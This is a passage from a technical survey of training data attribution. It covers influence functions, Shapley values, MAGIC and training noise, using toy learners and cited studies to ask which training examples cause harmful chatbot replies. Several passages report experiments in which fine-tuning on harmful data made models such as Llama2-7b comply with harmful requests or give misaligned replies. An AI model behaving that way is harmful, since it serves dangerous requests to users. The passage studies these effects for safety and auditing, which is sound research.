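A simple learner shows how much information tiny scores can carry. It has a single weight θ, which is also its prediction for every prompt. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if harmless. Of the 10,000 examples, 500 are harmful. The learner minimises the mean of (θ − y)² plus a penalty of 0.25θ², and the behaviour measure is θ.

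Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (mean of y)/1.25. The mean of y is 0.05, so θ = 0.04. The same formula gives the result of any removal:

| Examples removed | θ after retraining | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040000 | |
| One harmful | 0.039924 | −0.000076 |
| One harmless | 0.040004 | +0.000004 |
| All 500 harmful | 0 | −0.04 |

Theorem 22 applies with λ = 0.25 and κ = 1. The slope of the squared error is at most 2 when θ and y lie between 0 and 1, so σ = 2. The theorem limits the change in loss to 4/(2 × 0.25 × 10,000) = 0.0008, or twice that under ordinary retraining. Removing one harmful example raises the actual loss at y = 1 from 0.9216 to about 0.92175, an increase of 0.00015, which is less than a fifth of the 0.0008 limit.

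Every score is tiny, but sorting the examples by score would put all the harmful ones at the same end of the list. Each of the 500 harmful examples has a score of −0.000076, and each of the 9,500 harmless ones has a score of +0.000004. The harmful scores add up to −0.038, which is 95% of the change from removing all 500 together. The sum falls slightly short because each removal leaves fewer examples, so the next harmful example has a little more weight.

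The stability bound is consistent with this large group effect. At 0.0008 per removal, 500 removals could change the loss by up to 0.4. The actual loss at y = 1 rises by 0.078, from 0.9216 to 1.

Adding up scores can also be misleading. The 9,500 harmless scores add up to +0.038, so the total over all 10,000 examples is zero, even though the behaviour measure is 0.04. Sums of leave-one-out effects are much less reliable when examples can substitute for one another.

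Shapley values can be calculated exactly for this learner. They are about +0.00075 for each harmful example and about −0.000035 for each harmless one. The signs are the reverse of those for leave-one-out effects because a Shapley value measures what an example adds, while a leave-one-out effect measures what its removal does. The gap between the two groups is almost ten times as wide as it is for leave-one-out effects, much as the upper limits would suggest. But both scores separate the groups perfectly, so the wider gap doesn't improve the ranking.

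*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gap widens. It considers owners who each contribute a dataset, and measures that depend smoothly on the average features of the pooled data. When there are many owners, an owner's Shapley value is approximately the product of the dataset's relative size, a term for how its contents shift the measure, and a factor close to ln(n)/n, where n is now the number of owners. This last factor is the same for every owner, so it rescales the scores without reordering them. The approximation error is of order 1/n, only about ln(n) times smaller than the values themselves, so it could still change the order of owners with similar values.

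Jia and colleagues also use their limit to argue that if Shapley values for a stable learner are all close together, one can approximate them by giving every example an equal share of the total. They prove this for absolute error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all examples. This error shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

In the worked example, an equal share is 0.04/10,000 = 0.000004. A harmful example's true Shapley value is almost 190 times as large, and a harmless example's has the opposite sign. The total error is about 0.017, and the Shapley values themselves, measured in the same way, also come to about 0.017, so giving every example a score of zero would be almost as accurate. Tamine and colleagues warn that because Shapley values shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, an estimate is only useful if its error shrinks faster. Equal shares fail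 this test here, and they can't rank examples because they give every example the same score.

Jia and colleagues trained a penalised linear regression on medical data and found that a stronger penalty brought the Shapley values closer together, until the model began to fit the data badly. In the worked example, raising the penalty λ from 0.25 to 9 lowers θ from 0.04 to 0.005 and divides every leave-one-out effect by eight, but the ranking stays the same and each harmful example still accounts for about 0.19% of the behaviour. That share is small because there are 500 harmful examples, not because of the penalty.

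### Three meanings of "uninformative"

People who call leave-one-out scores uninformative may mean that no single example is a necessary cause of the behaviour, that nobody can distinguish the scores from noise, or that the scores don't rank the examples. The stability bound applies very differently to each of these claims.

The bound can show, without any retraining, that no single training example is a necessary cause of a behaviour, provided the behaviour is much larger than the change the bound allows. In the worked example, the proof of Theorem 22, adjusted for ordinary retraining, limits the change in θ to 0.0008. Removing any one training example would leave θ above 0.039, so no example accounts for more than 2% of the behaviour.

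The proviso about size is essential. Suppose only one of the 10,000 examples were harmful. Then θ would be 0.00008, and removing that example would bring it to zero. The example's score of −0.00008 would be almost the same as before, and the stability bound would be identical, but the example would be responsible for all of the behaviour. An investigator therefore has to compare the bound with the size of the behaviour or, for a yes-or-no outcome, with the distance from the threshold.

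An example can contribute even when no single example is necessary. Each of the 500 harmful examples raises θ, and together they produce all of it.

**The bound alone does not show that the scores are too small to measure.** It limits the size of the effect, but whether an investigator can detect that effect also depends on how much the results vary between training runs and on the number of repeated runs. The learner in the worked example has no such noise. Its training objective has a single minimum, so every run that reaches it gives the same θ, and an effect of 0.000076 is easy to see. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training a neural network twice on the same data can produce different models. An effect of the same size could then be impossible to detect in practice.

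The stability bound doesn't support the claim that attribution scores fail to rank training examples. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by a thousand would leave it unchanged. In the worked example, the learner is stable and the ranking is perfect, so stability doesn't make rankings useless. The worked example doesn't show that rankings are good in general, because its harmful training examples are all identical and nothing else affects the prediction.

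There is some evidence that scores are uneven in more realistic cases. Jia and colleagues computed Shapley values for 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that most were close to the average, while a few were much larger. *STRIDE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method based on training with subsets of the data, reports that influence is concentrated in a small fraction of examples across several datasets. Uneven scores can make a ranking useful, but only if the top-ranked examples are the ones that most influenced the behaviour.

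Showing that scores can't rank examples requires a reason to expect ties or errors, which nearest-neighbour classifiers provide. If a classifier takes a vote among the five training examples closest to a test point, removing any other example leaves that prediction unchanged. With 10,000 training examples, 9,995 would tie with a leave-one-out score of zero. Wu and colleagues prove that Shapley values can order these distant examples correctly, because in smaller subsets they would be among the nearest. In a test on images of clothing, leave-one-out scores from a nearest-neighbour classifier found mislabelled examples about as well as chance, and Shapley values did much better. These results are a stronger argument for Shapley values than the comparison of upper limits, and they don't depend on uniform stability, which nearest-neighbour rules lack.

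## Estimating the effect of a removal without retraining

Measuring every leave-one-out effect takes one retraining per example, so researchers usually estimate the effects from a single trained model. Most use influence functions, a method from robust statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning. The method uses calculus to find how the trained model would change if an example's weight were lowered very slightly, then extrapolates to full removal.

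### Deriving the influence function

Suppose the learner finds the parameters θ* that minimise

J(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

Here ℓ includes the penalty λ‖θ‖², as in Koh and Liang's version, so removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. The balance between loss and penalty therefore stays the same as in ordinary retraining.

Now give one example z a small extra weight w, and let θ(w) minimise J(θ) + w·ℓ(θ, z). With w = 0 this is the original problem, and with w = −1/n the example drops out completely. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every w

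∇J(θ(w)) + w·∇ℓ(θ(w), z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to w and then setting w to 0 gives

H·θ′(0) + ∇ℓ(θ*, z) = 0

H is the Hessian of J at θ*, a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply J curves in each direction. If H has an inverse, the parameters respond at the rate

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, z)

By the chain rule, the behaviour measure m changes at the rate ∇m(θ*)ᵀθ′(0). Multiplying by the weight change −1/n gives the estimate:

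Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

The example's gradient is its pull on the parameters. The inverse curvature turns that pull into a movement, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, and the behaviour gradient turns the movement into a change in m. The product ∇mᵀH⁻¹ is the same for every training example, so an investigator can compute it once and then score each example with a single dot product. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign.)

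In the 10,000-example learner with one weight, the curvature is 2.5. The behaviour measure is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. At θ = 0.04, a harmful example has the gradient 2(0.04 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.04 = −1.9. The estimated change from removing it is −1.9/(2.5 × 10,000) = −0.0000760, which matches the result of retraining. A harmless example has a gradient of 0.1, and the estimate of +0.000004 also matches retraining.

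The influence function avoids 10,000 retrainings here, but it gives the same tiny values that retraining would. If an example's true effect is too small to explain a behaviour, a perfect estimate of that effect will also be too small.

### Why stability makes the estimate more accurate

The influence function is a linear approximation, so it is most accurate when removing an example barely changes the parameters. In the five-point regression with an outlier, removing the outlier changes the parameters a lot and shifts the prediction at x = 10 by +8, but the influence function estimates only +4.4. For removing the ordinary point at x = 1, it estimates −0.145, and the true effect is −0.148.

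In this regression, the true effect equals the estimate divided by one minus the removed point's share of the total curvature. The outlier supplies 25/55 of the curvature, or 45%, and the tangent does not account for losing this curvature when the point is removed. In the 10,000-example learner, each example supplies 0.01% of the curvature, so the estimate is off by 0.01%.

Regularisation also reduces the estimate's error. With the penalty λ = 11, the outlier's true effect falls to +2.1 and the estimate to +1.4, which cuts the error from 3.6 to 0.7. In a smooth convex problem with a fixed penalty, the effect of one removal is proportional to 1/n and the error of the estimate to 1/n². The estimate is therefore least accurate for an unusually influential example, though in the regression it still ranks the outlier far above the ordinary point.

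Adding up estimates for a group is riskier. For the 500 harmful examples, the sum falls 5% short of the effect of removing them together, just as the sum of their true leave-one-out effects did.

### What fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Their loss surfaces often have flat directions, which leave the Hessian H without an inverse, and directions of negative curvature, which can make the formula give the wrong sign. Two training runs can also end at different minima, and a formula based on one minimum can't describe a jump to the other.

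Training also usually stops before it converges, whereas the influence function describes the converged solution. If the 10,000-example learner starts at θ = 0 and takes only five gradient steps of size 0.1, it reaches θ = 0.0305 instead of 0.04. Removing a harmful example and repeating the five steps changes θ by −0.000058, but the influence function at the stopping point gives −0.000077, which is a third too large.

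Researchers make H invertible by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In a model with one weight, this scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but with more weights the ranking can change. For example, damping of 0.1 reduces an effect by 1% in a direction with a curvature of 10, and by 91% in a direction with a curvature of 0.01.

The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately and represents its curvature as a product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the amount of curvature along each direction these matrices define. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this approximation to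 extend the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image models with 300 million.

### The early criticism and the replies

The best-known early criticism of influence functions is Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes the concern as the possibility that the estimates may become fragile once a network is deep enough.

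In their 2022 reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues argued that much of the apparent error comes from comparing influence functions with the wrong target. In a neural network, the damped formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response, which is how the trained model would change if it were made to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, close to what they were. Retraining from scratch doesn't impose this closeness, so it can produce a different model.

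The reply justifies the mathematics but doesn't help an investigator who wants to know what would have happened without the example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar learning in a small language model, trained 270 models with different groups of data removed to validate its method, but still cautions that its scores don't predict how large an effect retraining would have.

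Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions without assuming convexity. They compare them with unrolled differentiation, which differentiates each training update instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough. For the learner that stopped after five steps, unrolled differentiation gives about −0.00006, close to the true effect. As the number of steps grows, its estimate approaches the influence function's −0.000076.

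### Do influence functions work on language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly do not. In the main safety test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on a mix of 20 harmful examples and up to 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning raised Llama2-7b's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%. The researchers then took harmful replies from the fine-tuned models and checked whether each attribution method ranked a harmful training example first.

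With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the three gradient-based methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama2-7b. With 230 harmless examples, their accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected from a random pick. For a reply about insider trading, one method ranked an example about recycling paper first. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, was right 97.7% of the time.

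The test assumes that the harmful examples are the most influential ones, but the researchers did not check this by removing examples one at a time. The assumption is reasonable for the group, since fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone left compliance at 0.48%. It is less certain for individual examples, and the test also favours comparing representations because it rewards finding texts of the same kind. Still, advice on recycling paper seems unlikely to have done more to produce the insider-trading reply than any of the harmful examples did.

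Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failures, and the first concerns damping. They argue that when the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped curvature matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to a plain dot product of gradients. However, common approximations build the curvature matrix from the training gradients themselves, so those gradients lie in the very directions where the curvature matters. When the *LoRIF* researchers compared methods on GPT2-small, a plain dot product scored 0.06 and LoGRA, which includes curvature, scored 0.31. (These are linear datamodeling scores, explained below.)

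The second proposed explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged, which is a real problem for the formula. The third is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama2-7b's parameters by the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. This objection is weaker because influence functions multiply the parameter change by the behaviour gradient, so two changes of equal size can have very different predicted effects.

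The tests did not include EK-FAC. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) says the tests used default settings, which average scores over all of a model's layers, and suggests that choosing layers more carefully could improve the results.

The most direct recent challenge comes from Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. Comparing representations, the method that did best for Li and colleagues, did poorly throughout. The gradient-based methods also struggled at first, but two changes raised the share of correct documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points. One change was to score each document by its highest-scoring tokens only. The other was to replace the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct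 token. The two gradients are related by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% as large as the log-odds gradient, so a token the model has learned well contributes very little to the estimate.

The change also moves the score further from the leave-one-out effect. The influence function uses the gradient of the loss the model trained on, so when that gradient is close to zero, so is the predicted effect of removing the example. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found that the new scores did better on real facts when they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear approximation, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%. With EK-FAC and both changes, it grew from 30% to 46%. These tests removed groups of documents, and a group can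 be essential to a fact even if removing any one document would barely change the trained model.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the part they had removed, but for facts the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France. The model may have learned the facts from such sentences, since they are far more common than those that mention both. They also scaled every gradient to the same length, which stops a few very large gradients from dominating the ranking but discards the information needed to estimate the size of an effect.

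### MAGIC: differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids most of these approximations by applying unrolled differentiation exactly to one training run. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and treats the behaviour measure as a function of all n weights. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same weights always produce the same model. It then computes the derivative of the measure with respect to each weight.

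It does this by working backwards from the final model. At each training step, it reloads the model's state and the batch of examples used, calculates how each example's weight affected the measure through that step, and passes the remaining gradient back to the previous step. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all steps. The calculation doesn't require a minimum or an inverse Hessian, so unfinished training no longer causes error. The only approximation left is the tangent line, which estimates the effect of removing an example by scaling up the effect of a tiny change in its weight.

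For each behaviour measure, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is less than EK-FAC needs for one test point, but it adds up to a lot for many. MAGIC also works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights produces only a small change in the derivative. Standard training often isn't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take some work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

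### What the linear datamodeling score tests

Ilyas and Engstrom measured MAGIC's accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, the most common test of attribution methods. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of examples, and train a model on each subset. The attribution method predicts the behaviour measure for every subset, usually by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, averaged over test points, so a perfect score is 1.

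For an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, MAGIC scored 0.96 when the subsets left out 1% of the data (500 pictures), while the best earlier method scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples, MAGIC scored 0.97 with 1% left out (around 3,000 examples), and the earlier methods did no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20%, and MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share grew, as expected of a linear approximation.

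*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-2 with its own implementation and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983 and EK-FAC 0.257.

These were all fine-tuning or short training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports much worse results over a full training run of a small language model. The gradient that MAGIC passes backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplies it by about 90 over 1,000 steps, and a quarter of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the gradient's size fixed that, but the resulting correlations were only 0.217 and 0.168 in two runs. With just 12 subsets, those figures are consistent with either no correlation or a moderate one.

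A high linear datamodeling score is weak evidence about any one example. Suppose a method scores every example in the 10,000-example learner correctly, except for 40 of the 500 harmful ones, which it scores as harmless. If the subsets leave out random examples and the effects add up, the correlation between its predictions and the actual results is still about 0.96, the same as MAGIC's score for the image classifier. If the method misses only one harmful example, which could be the one under investigation, the correlation is 0.999.

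The score also compares only rankings, so it does not measure the size of the effects. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK before plotting them alongside the true losses, because the originals were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling, which matters when judging whether an example accounts for a large part of a behaviour.

Claims about single examples have to be tested by removing one example at a time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *dattri-LLM*. They trained GPT-2 further on 512 short passages for 16 steps, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The average rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.833 for MAGIC's scores and 0.845 for those of AdamW-influence, a method designed around the optimiser used in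 training.

This is good evidence that the best methods can rank single removals when the rest of the run stays fixed. But each passage was one of only 512, so removing it probably had a much larger effect than removing one example from a typical fine-tuning set. Even so, the researchers had to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and use higher numerical precision than usual to make the changes in loss measurable.

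## Telling one example's effect from random variation in training

Training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data usually differ. If an investigator removes one example, retrains once and compares the two models, the difference between them includes both the example's effect and this training noise. In a stable learner, the example's effect is small, so the noise can easily be larger.

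### Where training noise comes from

Neural network training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order. Some training procedures also use dropout or alter examples at random, for instance by flipping images. Some fast low-level software operations add a little more variation because they give slightly different results each time they run.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources separately. For each source, they trained 100 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, varying only that source. Each copy classified about 90% of the test images correctly, but any two copies disagreed on roughly 10.6% of them, whichever source varied.

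They then held every source of randomness fixed and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Copies that differed only in this way still classified 10.6% of the test images differently. In one such pair, one model reached 41% accuracy after three passes over the data and the other reached 31%. By the end of training, both were at about 90%.

In linear models, by contrast, the same tiny change to a starting weight altered no predictions, because their loss has a single minimum. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

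Suppose a model is trained twice with the same random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), once with a particular example and once without it. The weights begin to differ at the first step that uses the example, and from then on the two runs may drift as far apart as runs with different seeds. The difference between them therefore may not reflect what the example taught the model, because removing almost any other example might have changed the model just as much.

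### Stable on average, different from run to run

Summers and Dinneen note that learning theorists use the word "stability" in another sense. Their own experiments concern how strongly the final model depends on its starting weights, whereas uniform stability concerns how strongly the loss depends on the training data. When training is random, Hardt and colleagues apply the definition to averages over the random choices. For a removal, the condition is

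│mean of ℓ(A(S), z′) − mean of ℓ(A(S∖z), z′)│ ≤ β

A learner can meet this condition even if individual runs vary widely. Suppose the probability of a harmful reply is 0.2 in half of all runs and 0.8 in the other half. Removing an irrelevant example could push a given run from one outcome to the other but leave the split unchanged. The mean would stay at 0.5, yet an investigator who compared one run with the example and one without would see a change of 0.6 about half the time. Differential privacy also limits changes to the distribution of models, not to single runs.

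The proof by Hardt and colleagues works by showing that two matched runs stay close together, so it can't establish stability on average when matched runs diverge. Evidence for this stability then has to come from somewhere else, such as repeated training.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, mostly because the number of test images was limited. Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, so the runs were almost equally good overall.

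The runs were much less consistent on single images. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, so the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen runs gets it right is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%. Someone who removed an irrelevant example and retrained with a new seed would see the result for that image change between right and wrong just as often.

Jordan also found that errors on different images were almost independent across runs. Much of the noise therefore cancels when a behaviour measure averages over many prompts, but not when an investigator studies a single reply.

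The finding that runs are almost equally good overall had two exceptions. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model, its true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points across runs, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. Variation also rose when the test images differed in kind from the training images. For classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. The career-advice experiment shares both features, since Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and tested it mostly on questions unrelated to careers. The model's rate of misaligned replies may therefore vary more between runs than ordinary test accuracy does.

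### How many replies and runs one example requires

Suppose the learner with 10,000 training examples, 500 of them harmful, outputs a chatbot's rate of harmful replies, θ, and an investigator can estimate θ only by sampling replies and judging each one. With all the examples, the rate is 4%, and removing one harmful example lowers it by 0.0076 percentage points.

The usual standard for such a comparison is 5% significance and 80% power. The test then gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed, and it detects a real change of the expected size in 80% of cases. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of replies needed from each model is approximately

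N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.039924, N is about 104 million.

Sampling more replies gives a better estimate of one model's rate, but it doesn't remove training noise. The original learner has none, but suppose that the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.005, so that most runs fall between 3% and 5%. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Even if the investigator knew each model's rate exactly, the number of runs needed on each training set would be

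R = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · SD² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For one harmful example, R is about 68,000. Removing more examples makes the task much easier:

| Harmful examples removed | Fall in the rate | Replies per model | Runs per training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000076 | 104 million | 68,000 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 39,000 | 27 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 190 | 1 |

The replies column leaves out training noise and the runs column leaves out noise from sampling replies, but in practice the two kinds of noise add together. With 440 replies per model, the number Paulo and colleagues sampled, detecting the effect of one harmful example would take about 305,000 runs on each training set.

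A log-probability avoids the sampling problem, because an investigator can compute it directly from the model. It still varies between runs, however.

If the noise stays the same, the required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In a stable learner, one example's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so doubling the training set quadruples the number of runs.

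These figures also apply only to a single example chosen in advance. Testing all 10,000 examples this way would detect about 400 of the 500 harmful ones, but it would flag about 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones by chance. Each example would need nearly four times as many runs to make even one false alarm unlikely.

### An early measurement in small networks

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the effect of removing an image and retraining can be distinguished from training noise. To limit the computation, they used two tiny training sets: 150 MNIST images of three handwritten digits, and 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks from ten random seeds on each full set and on each version with one image missing. They kept the last five checkpoints (saved versions) of each run, which gave them 50 models per training set.

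They tested whether removing each training image changed the loss on each test image. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Network | Training images | What varied between runs | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | 150 (MNIST, three digits) | Starting weights | 0.331 |
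| Two-layer convolutional | 150 (MNIST, three digits) | Data order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 500 (CIFAR-10) | Starting weights | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 60,000 (all of MNIST) | Starting weights | 0.761 |
| Vision transformer | 150 (MNIST, three digits) | Data order | 0.786 |

Most single removals had no detectable effect when the starting weights varied. The result for all of MNIST comes from a sample of only 1,000 pairings. Fixing the starting weights made a large difference for the small network on three digits but a much smaller one on CIFAR-10, where the mean p-value stayed at around 0.5 to 0.6.

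The averages hide some reliable effects. In every experiment with convolutional networks, Nguyen and colleagues found pairs of training and test images in which removing the training image had a consistent effect on the test image. They found almost none for the vision transformer, a larger network that they adapted from a pretrained model. They recommend relying on attribution only for pairs whose effect is consistent across runs, which an investigator can identify only by training the model repeatedly.

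The p-values should be read with some caution. The test compares each of the 50 models trained with an image against each of the 50 trained without it, and it treats the resulting 2,500 differences as independent, which makes the p-values too small. But the two groups started from the same sets of random weights, so they shared some of their noise. Ignoring this makes the p-values too large.

If no removal had any effect, a correct test would give p-values that average 0.5. The higher averages in the table suggest that ignoring the shared noise was the bigger problem in those experiments. A test that matched models by their starting weights might have detected more effects.

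### Averaging over matched runs

Matching works because two runs with the same seed can share much of their noise, which cancels when one subtracts one result from the other. If r is the correlation between the two results in a matched pair, the variance of their difference is

2 · SD² · (1 − r)

For the chatbot with a 4% rate of harmful replies, a correlation of 0.99 would reduce the requirement from 68,000 runs on each training set to about 680 matched pairs. With a correlation of zero, matching would not reduce the number of runs. Experiments by Summers and Dinneen suggest that the correlation could be low in long runs from random weights, since a tiny disturbance made their networks diverge.

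*LoRIF* tested the effect of removing single sequences from a training set of 1,024, using 2,550 runs. Within each of the 50 seeds, it matched the full-data model and the 50 reduced-data models by giving them the same starting weights and data order. When the researchers removed a sequence, they left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight so that every other sequence stayed in its place. They also switched off dropout and made the low-level operations repeatable.

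For each removed sequence and each test passage, they subtracted the loss of the full-data model from the loss of the matching reduced-data model. They then averaged the difference over the 50 seeds:

average effect = (1/50) · [Δ₁ + … + Δ₅₀]

Averaging 50 independent differences reduces the remaining noise by a factor of √50, or about seven. The researchers averaged the attribution scores over the same seeds and compared the two rankings of the removed sequences, finding a mean rank correlation of about 0.40. They had chosen the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the result is not limited to examples that the method rated as influential.

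A correlation of 0.40 shows that removing single examples had measurable effects. It probably understates how well the scores track the true effects, because any noise remaining in the measurements would lower the correlation even for a perfect method.

However, the training set was unusually small. The full corpus has 227 times as many sequences (232,585). If each effect shrank by that factor and the noise stayed the same, matching this test's precision would take about 227² (over 50,000) times as many seeds. The researchers instead removed groups of at least 128 sequences from the full corpus, using three seeds.

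Matching is not essential if there are enough runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and used unrolled differentiation to estimate the effect of removing single examples. Their predictions barely correlated with the results of individual retrainings. But when they averaged the predictions and the results over hundreds of seeds, chosen independently for the original and retrained models, the correlation approached 0.9. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining still works but is noisy.

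### Asking about this model or about the learner

An average over seeds describes the learner, so it predicts what would happen, on average, if someone trained a new model without the example. *Datamodels* (2022) states that its method studies the whole range of models a training procedure can produce, not any specific one. This prediction is the relevant one for a developer who plans to delete an example and retrain.

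Someone harmed by a deployed chatbot may want to know about that particular model instead. Ilyas and Engstrom explain why an average can't answer this. If an attribution method predicts the outcome of retraining, its mean squared error is

(prediction − mean outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from training noise. In the chatbot example, even a perfect prediction of the mean rate would typically be off by about 0.005 for any one run, which is 66 times the effect of removing a harmful example.

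Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the second term by working on one fixed run. The leave-one-out effect then has one exact value, which a single retraining can measure. That value holds only for the chosen run, and another seed could give an effect of a different size or the opposite sign. Averaging MAGIC's estimates over many seeds gives an estimate for the learner rather than for one run.

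An exact value can still be hard to interpret. If any small disturbance to a run changes the final model, then removing the example changes it, but so would removing nearly any other example. How the example is removed could also matter, because leaving a gap in one batch, as in *LoRIF*, disturbs training less than moving every later example forward by one place. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid much of this difficulty by requiring smooth training.

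Fixing the run also requires a record of it, and outside investigators often have only the finished model. For such cases, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes training the finished model further, once on the full dataset and once without the example, and comparing the results. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example. It doesn't show what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the example, because both runs start from a model that has already learned from it.

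### Comparing whole distributions

An average can also hide changes that matter for safety. Suppose every training run produces a chatbot that gives harmful replies 4% of the time. If one example is removed, 95% of runs produce a chatbot that never gives harmful replies, and the other 5% produce one that gives them 80% of the time. The average is still 4%, but a developer who trains only one model now has a 5% chance of getting a much more harmful one.

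Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of the behaviour measure across runs with the example and its distribution across runs without it. This difference can be the change in mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. In a simple regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point did. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

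Different measures of influence can also give high ranks to different data. The researchers retrained a network on handwritten digits with random groups of examples missing, and ranked the groups by influence. Of the groups in the top 10% by change in the mean, 54% were also in the top 10% by Wasserstein distance, but only 11% were in the top 10% by change in variance.

Comparing distributions still requires many runs. The Wasserstein distance between two finite sets of runs is almost never zero, even when both sets used the same data, so an investigator has to check whether the distance after removing an example is larger than noise alone would produce.

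*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison with noise into its definition of influence, which measures how easily a statistical test could tell training runs with an example from runs without it. The paper illustrates this with two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain only once may prefer the certain gain from removing the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best may prefer to remove the second.

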